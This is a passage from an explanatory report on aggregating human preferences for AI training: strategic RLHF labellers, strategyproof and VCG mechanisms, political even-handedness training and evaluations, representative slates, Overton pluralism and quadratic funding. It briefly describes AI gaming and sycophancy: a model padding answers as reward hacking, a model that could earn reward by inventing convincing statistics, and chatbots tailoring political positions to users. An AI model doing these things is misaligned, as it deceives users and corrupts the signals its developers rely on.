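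Closing the data would slow down attackers, but accounts could still feign viewpoints, and outsiders would find it harder to detect the deception. Truong and colleagues had to study X's algorithm because Meta and TikTok don't share their data or algorithms. Sampling suits an open system better than a hidden rule does, because a group can read the sampling code and still not know which accounts X will ask about a note.

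### How one labeller can steer a chatbot

Developers of chatbots face a similar problem if labellers care how the finished model behaves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends treating data collection as mechanism design, the branch of economics about designing rules under which self-interested people produce good results.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in ordinary RLHF, a labeller always gains by overstating a true preference, and gains more by overstating it more. Labellers can easily exaggerate even when they can only choose between two answers. Someone with a slight preference might honestly choose one kind of answer 60% of the time, but could exaggerate by choosing it every time.

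An example from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening and colleagues, shows how lying pays under MaxMin-RLHF. Suppose labeller 1 cares only about detail, while labeller 2 cares equally about detail and warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. Labeller 1 can pretend to dislike warmth:

| Answer | Labeller 1, honest | Labeller 1, dishonest | Labeller 2 |
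|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If the labellers report honestly, the method chooses A, because A's minimum satisfaction is 0.50 and B's is 0.375. The lie lowers A's apparent minimum to 0, so the method chooses B. Labeller 1's real satisfaction then rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and labeller 2's falls from 0.50 to 0.375.

Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, one rater can cause a near-total loss by falsely claiming to care intensely about an irrelevant feature. The chatbot then chooses an answer full of that feature, which gives the liar a tiny benefit and everyone else nothing.

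### The price of making honesty the best choice

A training method is strategyproof if honest reporting is each labeller's best choice, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction.

The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. According to this theorem, if a voting rule never rewards lying and can produce at least three different winners, it must always follow the same voter. A rule that uses chance and never rewards lying can only pick at random which voter to follow, or choose between two options fixed in advance.

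Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer that the other nine find almost worthless, but all ten rank the same compromise a close second, so it would satisfy everyone almost completely. A rule that follows one labeller satisfies only that person, so average satisfaction is about a tenth. The proof includes many possible compromises, so a rule that chooses between two fixed options will usually miss the right one. In this case, strategyproofness rules out the kind of answer that bridging is supposed to find.

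This is a worst case, and real labellers often agree more. Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the limit under extra assumptions:

1. Estimate how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of an answer, along with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Train the chatbot to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

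The median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five labellers give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the last can report 500 instead of 5 without moving the median from 3. The average would rise from 3 to 102.

Labellers can still gain a little from lying, because the method has to estimate their weights from a limited number of comparisons. The upper bound on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so collecting four times as many from each labeller halves it. The comparisons also have to cover every kind of answer the chatbot could learn to give, including bad ones.

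The method assumes that a developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making answers more detailed without making them longer. It also takes little account of how strongly people feel, because the median protects against liars partly by ignoring a minority's strong objections. If 60 labellers give a feature a weight of +0.1 and 40 give it −1, the median is +0.1 but the average is −0.34. The chatbot's answers would include the feature even though removing it would raise average satisfaction. The paper's proof that the method approaches the best possible chatbot requires the median to be close to the average, which isn't true in a lopsided case like this.

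### Paying for honest reports

A developer can also get around the theorem by charging labellers for influence. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, ask each labeller to divide 100% of their support between the possible answers. Suppose one labeller divides it 60/40 between two answers and all the others divide it 20/80. A rule that takes the lowest share for each answer and rescales the results to total 100% gives 33/67. If the first labeller claims 87/13 instead, the result becomes 60/40, which is that labeller's real opinion, however many others there are.

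To prevent this, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges people for the harm that their reports cause to others:

charge to labeller i = others' loss under the chosen result − others' loss under the result that suits them best

Suppose one labeller values answer A at $3, while two others value answer B at $2 each. B wins by $4 to $3, and the first labeller pays nothing. If the first labeller claims that A is worth $6, A wins, but that labeller must pay the $4 that the others lose, which is $1 more than A is worth to them.

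Park and colleagues proved that such charges make honesty the best choice under a family of rules, including one based on the product of labellers' shares. A developer could therefore, at least in theory, reward broad support and honest reporting at the same time. Their experiments tested reward models on text summaries but did not test the charges.

Few labellers would accept a job where they had to pay to express an unusual opinion. Park and colleagues suggest that governments could impose these charges like a tax, or that large companies could build them into labellers' pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

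Fake accounts also break the mechanism. In the example, the first labeller could open a second account and report a $5 value for A from each. Removing either account would still leave A ahead by $5 to $4, so neither would pay anything. VCG charges therefore need reliable identity checks, as Community Notes does.

Other proposals change what the developer pays for or how people report. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies similar charges when people only compare options, but it covers resource allocation, not language model training. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a system in which honest workers earn more influence or pay over time.

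*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods for questions with no answer key. Output agreement pays people when their answers match someone else's, which could push members of a minority to imitate the majority. The Bayesian truth serum reduces this pressure by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Both methods depend on raters mainly wanting the payment, but a committed activist may give up a small bonus to influence a widely used chatbot.

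A developer can also give some people's ratings more weight without paying anyone. In *Users as Annotators* (2025), users choose between answers from two models, one known to be better, and their ratings count for more if they tend to choose the better model's answers. This should catch careless raters, but a strategic rater could pass by judging ordinary answers honestly and lying only about politics.

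Careless and unsure raters may be a more common problem than strategic ones, and removing them also changes the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those annotators may have had no settled opinion or understood the question differently. A developer who treats every irregular rating as manipulation could remove people who answered in good faith and change what the model learns.

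## Training chatbots to treat opposing political views alike

Political consistency training uses a language model instead of human labellers to judge a chatbot's answers, which removes labellers' incentives to lie. It rewards the chatbot for answering political questions helpfully and without leaning left or right, on the assumption that people on both sides would accept such answers. Nobody from either side rates the answers during training, so the reward is only a stand-in for their approval.

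Phan, Kim and colleagues developed the method, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and described it in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). They wanted to correct slants that people can see only by comparing answers. For example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticised only particular laws and movements. A user who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

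### The two judges and their rewards

The team started with Wikipedia's list of about 1,000 controversial issues and had a model pick the roughly 500 with a clear left-right divide in American or Western politics. From these they made 1,000 training prompts. Half are one-sided requests, such as "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a policy, movement or person associated with one side. The other half are requests of the form "Tell me about [topic]".

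Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers under separate instructions for each kind of prompt. For one-sided requests, it scored helpfulness from 0 to 5:

| Score | Typical answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gibberish or off topic | −4 |
| 1 | Refuses, lectures or argues the opposite | −2 |
| 2 | Mostly hedging | −1 |
| 3 | Lacks specific evidence or hedges heavily | −0.5 |
| 4 | Gives specific evidence | 1 |
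| 5 | Also keeps a measured tone and deals with strong objections | 2 |

For open prompts, the judge placed each answer on a scale between two "anchor" answers. Gemini had written these under instructions to appear neutral while subtly favouring the left or the right. The judge also scored how much substance the answer had, and training multiplied the two results:

reward = balance points × substance points

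| Position between the anchors | No real content (0 points) | Sits on the fence (1 point) | Reaches a real conclusion (3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong slant (1 point) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mild slant (2 points) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced (4 points) | 0 | 4 | **12** |

Multiplying the points stops the model from earning reward with an empty answer. If training added the points instead, an empty but balanced answer would earn 4, as much as a strongly slanted answer that reaches a conclusion. Under the actual rule, the empty answer earns 0. A mildly slanted answer that reaches a conclusion also beats a balanced one that doesn't commit to a view, by 6 to 4. The conclusion can be qualified, as long as the answer commits to a judgement.

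Claude 3 Opus, an older model, had the most even framing of any commercial model the team tested, but also the lowest helpfulness score, at 24.4%. Rewarding helpfulness alone would cause the opposite problem, because a model could write propaganda for whichever side asked.

Despite the method's name, training never compares mirrored answers. Equal treatment has to come indirectly, from the chatbot answering every one-sided request fully and every open request in a balanced way.

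### Results of political consistency training

The team trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, and compared pairs of answers only when testing it. The test used 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, with 20 requests about each. The team used GPT-5.5 to check the two answers in each pair together for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as loaded words or extra caveats for one side, and to report no, slight or frequent bias.

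A separate score, Helpfulness Consistency, averages the helpfulness of individual answers, so it doesn't measure consistency directly. A model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as one that half-helped both.

The last column of the table shows results on a public test from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test compares a model's answers to opposing requests.

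| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | **61.5%** | **95.1%** | **98%** |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The improvement is large, but the trained model is still some way from framing opposing views evenly. If the three verdicts count as 100%, 50% and 0%, a model that showed a slight bias in every pair would score 50%.

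The model's framing score rose by more than 30 points with all five test wordings, including the four that do not match the training prompts, which suggests that it did not just learn the format. Its policy preferences also moved towards the centre, but remained closer to those of Democratic politicians than to those of Republican ones. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position, and suggest that developers could aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly instead.

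Instructions alone did not produce the same result. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions Anthropic uses on its website, its even framing rose to 50.8% but its helpfulness fell to 52.4%. Those instructions tell Claude to end one-sided pieces with opposing views or factual disputes, and the helpfulness judge marks down answers that discuss opposing views at length. Whether the instructions made Claude worse therefore depends on whether a user who asks for one side should also hear the other.

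### What a model judge can miss

Because a judge might favour the habits of its own model family, the team repeated the test with three more judges. The trained model came first every time, with framing scores between 45.2% and 61.5%. Phan and colleagues say the ranking of models held across judges, but only first and last place stayed the same, with the untrained Qwen3-14B always last. Among the six commercial models in this comparison, GPT-5.5 had the best combined score when it was the judge and came fourth under each of the other judges. The gaps were small, so this may not be favouritism.

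All four judges also used the same rubric, so their agreement doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans would see the answers as balanced. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning and recognised far-left content more accurately than far-right content (19.2% versus 2.0%). A judge that sees neutral text as left-leaning could give full marks to answers that lean slightly right.

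The anchors can also shift the target. If the right-wing anchor is more extreme than the left-wing one, the midpoint between them leans right. The team checked that the anchors differed clearly and leaned the intended way, but this doesn't show that they were equally far from the centre. GPT-5.5 failed this check because 55.4% of its pairs were hard or impossible to tell apart.

Another weakness is that the helpfulness judge looks for specific dates, statistics and court cases, but its instructions don't tell it to check that they are real. A model could therefore gain reward by inventing a convincing statistic for each side.

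### How Anthropic and OpenAI define even-handedness

Both companies published their methods in late 2025, a few months after the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors.

Anthropic says it has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss different perspectives on subjects like abortion without taking sides. The company tested its finished models with a system prompt that also asked for even-handedness, so the results don't measure how much the training contributed.

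OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation meant for both testing and training, but doesn't explain how the scores enter training. The two tests differ in what the judge sees:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,350 pairs of opposing requests | About 500, covering 100 topics in five political slants |
| What the judge reads | Both answers in a pair | One answer at a time |
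| Main standard | Similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence | Absence of five kinds of bias |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 thinking |

OpenAI distinguishes five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, selectively covering one side, and refusing without good reason. Selective coverage doesn't count as bias if the user asked for one side.

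A model could do well on one company's test and badly on the other's. If it echoed angry liberals and angry conservatives equally, its answers might match well enough to pass Anthropic's test, but OpenAI's would penalise both answers. Conversely, a judge that reads one answer at a time could miss the difference between GPT-5.5's answers on Islam and Christianity.

In Anthropic's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of verdicts, compared with 85% agreement in a similar test with human graders. Models that agree more often than people do may still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and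 neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models. Emotionally charged prompts caused the most bias, especially those from a liberal viewpoint. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and code, showed signs of political bias. If one in 100 responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

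### When the chatbot knows the user's politics

Both companies' tests use single prompts, although users often reveal their politics during a conversation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 longer conversations in which scripted users differed only in their political identity. Each user revealed that identity through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

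On abortion, GPT took a position and adapted it to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused to give any user a position. Claude gave strongly conservative users a position 35% of the time and almost never gave one to anyone else. Grok accommodated conservatives but not liberals. Timoneda found that Grok 3 had accommodated liberals on abortion but Grok 4.3 no longer did. An average bias score would not have shown this kind of change.

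A chatbot could win approval from both political sides by agreeing with each user, without finding any common ground. To reward cross-group approval, developers therefore need people on both sides to judge the same answer.

### How partisans rate the same answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected such judgements in 2025. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

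Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured approval rather than slant, because an answer without a noticeable slant can still be useless. They divided 7,434 American participants by their position on each of 20 issues rather than by party. Positions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, were only weakly related to the usual liberal-conservative divide.

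Their definition of a neutral answer first excludes any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Of the remaining answers, it chooses the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. This rule can be as strict as max-min. For example, it would choose an answer with an approval score of 0.62 from both sides over one with 0.61 from one side and 0.80 from the other.

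The team collected default answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write one-sided answers and balanced ones with a short paragraph for each side. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues and scores under the three welfare rules from the start of the report, counting both sides equally.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
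| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | **0.685** | **0.68** | **0.47** |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.670 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.660 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.610 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.610 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The balanced answer wins under all three rules, because people's approval falls only a little when an answer includes the other side's view, but much more when it leaves out their own. On these averages, a plain mean would favour a one-sided answer only if more than about 78% of raters were on that side. Grok's default answer shows that a small gap in approval between the sides isn't enough, since both sides liked it less than the balanced one.

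Balanced answers did worse in some cases than on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to including the other side at all. Approval also fell when the question itself was politically charged.

### Whether neutral answers are more trusted or more accurate

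People tend to trust answers they see as neutral. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants in the Westwood study considered neutral answers higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. Stray and colleagues found that approval of an answer correlated strongly with trust in the model behind it. The same people answered both questions at the same time, so generally liking an answer could explain part of the correlation.

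In an experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT a misconception they held about economic policy. A warning that ChatGPT was biased made it 28% less persuasive. A reputation for neutrality could therefore help a chatbot correct false beliefs, but it could also make the chatbot's errors more persuasive.

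None of these studies tested whether neutral answers were more accurate. Asking participants to rate accuracy would not show this, because research on news credibility cited by Stray and colleagues found that people's judgements of accuracy, fairness and honesty rise and fall together. Stray and colleagues suggest that having to satisfy both sides might encourage factual answers, but they chose questions about values and did not test this. As with Community Notes, agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the two sides can recognise errors and don't make the same ones.

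### The false-balance objection

Treating opposing views alike can mislead users when the evidence favors one side. Suppose 18 of 20 good studies find that a policy does not raise unemployment. One user asks for evidence that it does, and another asks for evidence that it doesn't. A chatbot that gives both users equally strong cases has to exaggerate the other two studies or hold back most of the 18.

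Comparing people and institutions raises the same difficulty. The test for political consistency training matches *The Guardian* with the *Daily Mail*. If one newspaper had published more false stories than the other, accurate answers about the two would be uneven, and a judge might call that bias.

Training for truthfulness may also conflict with treating opposing views alike. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and co-authors, who found that such training itself produced a left-leaning bias. Phan and colleagues take this as a reason to correct the bias afterwards. That makes sense if the truthfulness data had a political slant unrelated to truth. But if the evidence on some subjects favours one side, the same correction would make the model less truthful.

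Developers usually reply by limiting equal treatment to open questions. OpenAI requires coverage of several views only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", and Anthropic asks for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Timoneda's audit suggests that chatbots can make this distinction, because five of the six systems kept to their positions on climate change and Nazism whatever the user's politics. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

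Another reply is that fairness means applying the same standards to each side, even if the conclusions differ. Phan and colleagues argue that a strong opinion need not be biased if the speaker judges everyone the same way. Their rubric lists both false balance and greater scepticism towards one side's claims as forms of bias. A chatbot can also present the case a position's supporters would make and then say how well the evidence supports it. In the example, it could describe the two studies and mention the other 18.

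Under both replies, someone still has to decide which questions are open. Some participants in the Stray study complained of false balance even on questions about values. One insisted that there was no other side to consider on school vouchers. Harrison reports that Hall worries neutral answers could also reinforce the status quo, and that he advises companies to decide which values they won't be neutral about.

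Many political questions mix facts and values. Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, but how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay is a value judgment. A developer could include an accuracy score among the scores multiplied together in political consistency training, so that a balanced answer with a false claim received a reward of zero. The accuracy judge would need a reliable source of facts that didn't depend on either side's approval.

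## Rewarding coalitions: representative slates and matching funds

Stray and colleagues looked for single answers that people on both sides of an issue would approve. Other designs reward support from coalitions without requiring everyone's approval. A coalition is a group of people who share a view or unite behind one project.

A representative slate gives each sufficiently large like-minded group its own statement, so disagreement stays visible. A matching fund adds money to private donations, and some funds add more when the donors rarely support the same things. One hostile group can give a statement a low score under the group-informed consensus measure that Polis uses, whereas opponents in a matching fund just don't donate.

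### How a slate represents large groups

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, used a language model to condense the opinions of n people into a slate of k statements, each representing about n/k people. Each person's rating of a statement measures how fully it captures their view.

The slate has to satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. The organiser must be able to assign n/k people to each statement so that no coalition has a valid complaint. A coalition has a valid complaint if, for some rating level θ:

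1. It has at least n/k members.
2. Every member would rate some other possible statement at θ or higher.
3. Every member rates their assigned statement below θ.

The other statement can be one that nobody has written yet. However, a coalition can't complain if even one of its members is well represented, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that everyone in a large group will be satisfied. Fish and colleagues show that it is sometimes impossible to satisfy a stricter rule that lets a coalition complain whenever all its members prefer another statement.

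They also chose to give each person one statement that fits them well instead of measuring average agreement with the whole slate, which would have favoured vague, inoffensive statements.

### The algorithm with 100 people and five statements

The algorithm builds the slate one statement at a time. With 100 people and five statements, each round works as follows:

1. The language model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
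2. The algorithm assigns that statement to the 20 remaining people who rate it highest.
3. Those 20 people leave the pool.

Suppose 45 people hold position X, 35 hold Y and 20 hold Z. On a scale from 0 to 6, everyone gives 6 to a statement of their own position and 1 to a statement of any other position. The best compromise between X and Y gets 3 from each of those groups.

| Round | People remaining (X / Y / Z) | Statement added | Rating from the 20 people assigned |
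|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 / 35 / 20 | For X | 6 |
| 2 | 25 / 35 / 20 | For X, with different reasons | 6 |
| 3 | 5 / 35 / 20 | For Y | 6 |
| 4 | 5 / 15 / 20 | For Z | 6 |
| 5 | 5 / 15 / 0 | Compromise between X and Y | 3 |

If the organiser had picked the five most popular statements, all five could have favoured X. The algorithm instead gives Z a statement of its own. If Z had only 19 supporters, the guarantee would not cover them. A group of 5% would need a slate of 20 statements to be guaranteed one.

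The last 15 supporters of Y get a compromise, although they would rate another statement on the slate at 6. That statement already represents 20 other people. These 15 have no grounds to object, because any coalition of 20 Y supporters would include at least five who already have the statement they want.

The same reasoning proves the guarantee in general. Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement 5 or higher. While all 20 are still in the pool, the model can choose that statement, so whatever it chooses must have a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The first of them to leave therefore gets a statement they rate 5 or higher, so the coalition has no valid complaint.

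### The abortion trial

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion and rate five example statements. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then predicted how each person would rate new statements. On ratings withheld from the model, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a 0-to-6 scale.

GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a like-minded group but bad at finding such groups. The team therefore used clustering to find the groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

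Of the five statements in the finished slate, three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship. This split roughly matches a poll that Fish and colleagues cite, in which 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases.

A new sample of 100 people rated these statements and five that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing everyone's opinions. For each slate, the team assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

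| | Algorithm's slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented | 84 | 78 |
| People who felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Largest coalition preferring a statement on the other slate | 5 | 9 |

The last row gives counts for coalitions whose members all met the same rating threshold. Both counts were well below the 20 people needed for a valid complaint, but the team could check each slate only against the other slate's statements.

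The algorithm's slate did slightly better on every measure. Its main advantage is the guarantee, which holds only if the language model performs its tasks perfectly. Fish and colleagues therefore suggest letting participants vote on each other's statements too, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements gives a coalition a valid complaint.

### Word limits, model errors and cost

A slate with a fixed number of statements can still be long. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) instead limits the total number of words, which the algorithm divides between groups. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the majority's view gets 90% of the words. Two statements of equal length would include both views but mislead readers about how common they are.

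They also proved how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose the model misjudges ratings by up to one point and always finds a statement with at least 80% of the support that the best one would get. For a statement that uses a fifth of the words, the guarantee then covers coalitions of 25 people in 100 instead of 20. If everyone in such a coalition would give that statement at least a certain rating, at least one of them must rate their assigned statement no more than two points below it.

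The team tested the method on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Average ratings ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6. The method beat all four alternatives on every dataset, though two of the 16 differences could plausibly be due to chance. The ratings are GPT-4o's predictions of what people would say, made with a different prompt from the one used to build the slates.

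Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes to produce and required GPT-4o to read 9.6 to 25.4 million tokens. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies proportional representation in systems that simulate people's views while answering a user. It notes that writing statements this way takes many calls to a language model, which is a serious drawback when someone is waiting for a reply.

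Large populations are also difficult because a model can read only a limited number of opinions at once. Fish and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a process that reads an eighth of the population at a time needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the population. Random samples are enough if opinions follow a simpler pattern, such as varying along three dimensions. The sample size then doesn't depend on the population, but its upper bound grows with at least the fourth power of k, the number of statements, so doubling k multiplies the bound by more than 16.

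### Answers that cover the range of reasonable views

A chatbot can also represent several groups within one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model Overton-pluralistic if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time. The paper acknowledges that this range is difficult to define.

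Overton pluralism has no proportionality rule, so a reasonable view held by 2% of people counts as much as one held by 60%. This protects small minorities better than a slate of five does, but it can make rare views look common. The paper suggests stating how much support each answer has, but adds that this is hard for current models.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. A model's score is the share of opinion clusters that its answer represents. The eight models tested averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. The paper's automated judge ranked answers much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, so developers can test new models without repeating the survey.

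*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that the models covered fewer views after the user revealed a belief.

Covering more views can also lower approval. Stray and colleagues point out that adding one group's view may make another group like the answer less, and that long answers are harder to read, yet the coverage score never falls when an answer adds a view. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between coverage and political neutrality in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' data, so developers can't assume that rewarding coverage will produce answers that both sides see as neutral.

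A model can also raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of, including views that nobody holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity:

coverage = matched views / all views that people support

validity = matched views / all views in the answer

If people support five views and an answer lists eight, including four of those five, its coverage is 80% (four of five) and its validity is 50% (four of eight). Both scores depend on who decided which views count as supported.

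### Training a model for coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, turned coverage into a reward. The model lists several perspectives and then summarises them. A second model matches each perspective to at most one entry on a reference list, which stops the first model from claiming credit twice for the same idea. Training adds three scores:

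reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Uniqueness is the share of listed perspectives that don't repeat each other. When Fu and colleagues removed this term, answers kept getting longer during training, whereas their length stabilised with the term in place. They describe the lengthening as reward hacking, because the model was padding its answers to increase its chances of a match.

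The reward still has no validity term, so the model isn't penalized for listing a perspective that no group holds, as long as it differs from the others on the list. A language model also generated the reference perspectives, which people then reviewed, so a view that the first model didn't generate earns no reward.

On the team's own test, training raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to 46.7. The untrained model scored 27.2 when asked for several perspectives, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. On an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, the same training raised the small model's score only from 0.326 to 0.359, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. Much of the gain therefore seems specific to the kind of reference list used in training.

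### Quadratic funding

Slates and Overton-pluralistic answers give separate groups a voice but don't reward them for working together. Matching funds can do that. In 2018, Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding, in which a project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on gets this total:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

The fund pays the difference between this total and the donations. If one person gives $100, the fund adds nothing, because the total is also $100. If 100 people give $1 each, the total is $10,000 and the fund pays $9,900.

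The formula addresses a standard problem with public goods. People give too little to a park or a piece of free software because most of the benefit goes to others. Under quadratic funding, a self-interested donor keeps giving until the benefit they personally get from another dollar of project funding equals

√cᵢ / (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)

These shares add up to 1 across all donors, so the last dollar of funding produces one dollar of total benefit. This is the economists' condition for the right amount of spending.

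This result assumes that donors decide independently and that the fund can pay every match in full. Real funds usually divide a fixed pool in proportion to the matches the formula gives. The independence assumption is also easy to exploit. Someone with $100 can open 100 accounts and give $1 from each, turning $100 into $10,000. A project's owner could get the same result by giving 100 friends a dollar each to donate.

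Donors can have a similar effect without cheating. Members of a club who all like the same project count as independent supporters, although their agreement is weak evidence that anyone outside the club would benefit.

### Discounts for donors who usually agree

The match is a sum over pairs of donors, because

(√c₁ + √c₂)² = c₁ + c₂ + 2√(c₁c₂)

The last term is the match that this pair attracts. A fund can multiply each pair's term by a discount d, which is close to 1 for donors who rarely support the same projects and close to 0 for donors who usually do. In Buterin's 2019 proposal, d falls as two donors' giving overlaps more, which caps the total match that any one pair can attract across all projects at a fixed amount.

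Suppose a fund has $10,000 to divide between two projects and every donor gives $1. Project A has 40 donors, all from one cluster of people with similar giving histories. Project B has 30 donors, ten from each of three clusters. The fund sets d at 0.1 for pairs of donors in the same cluster and 1 for pairs in different clusters.

| Situation | Match for A | Match for B |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | $6,420 | $3,580 |
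| Discount within clusters | $1,992 | **$8,008** |
| Discount, but A's donors pass as two clusters of 20 | $5,828 | $4,172 |
| Discount, but B's donors have become one cluster | $6,420 | $3,580 |

Without the discount, A gets more money than B because it has more donors. With the discount, B gets four fifths of the money, because 300 of its 435 pairs combine donors from different clusters, while A's donors all belong to one cluster.

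The third row shows how one group can get more matching money by splitting itself in two. If half of A's donors had given to one set of unrelated projects and half to another, the fund would treat their support for A as coming from two unconnected groups, and A's match would nearly triple. Identity checks wouldn't prevent this because all 40 donors are real people. Such checks can stop one person from posing as 100, as they can on Community Notes.

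The fourth row shows the opposite problem. If B's donors like working together and start funding the same projects, the fund reclassifies them as one cluster and they lose their bonus, so the rule rewards alliances only while they are new.

A discount can also penalise projects that deserve support. A well in a remote village may matter greatly to the villagers and to nobody else. Their donations would look just like those of a colluding club, because donation records show that people give to the same projects but not why they do.

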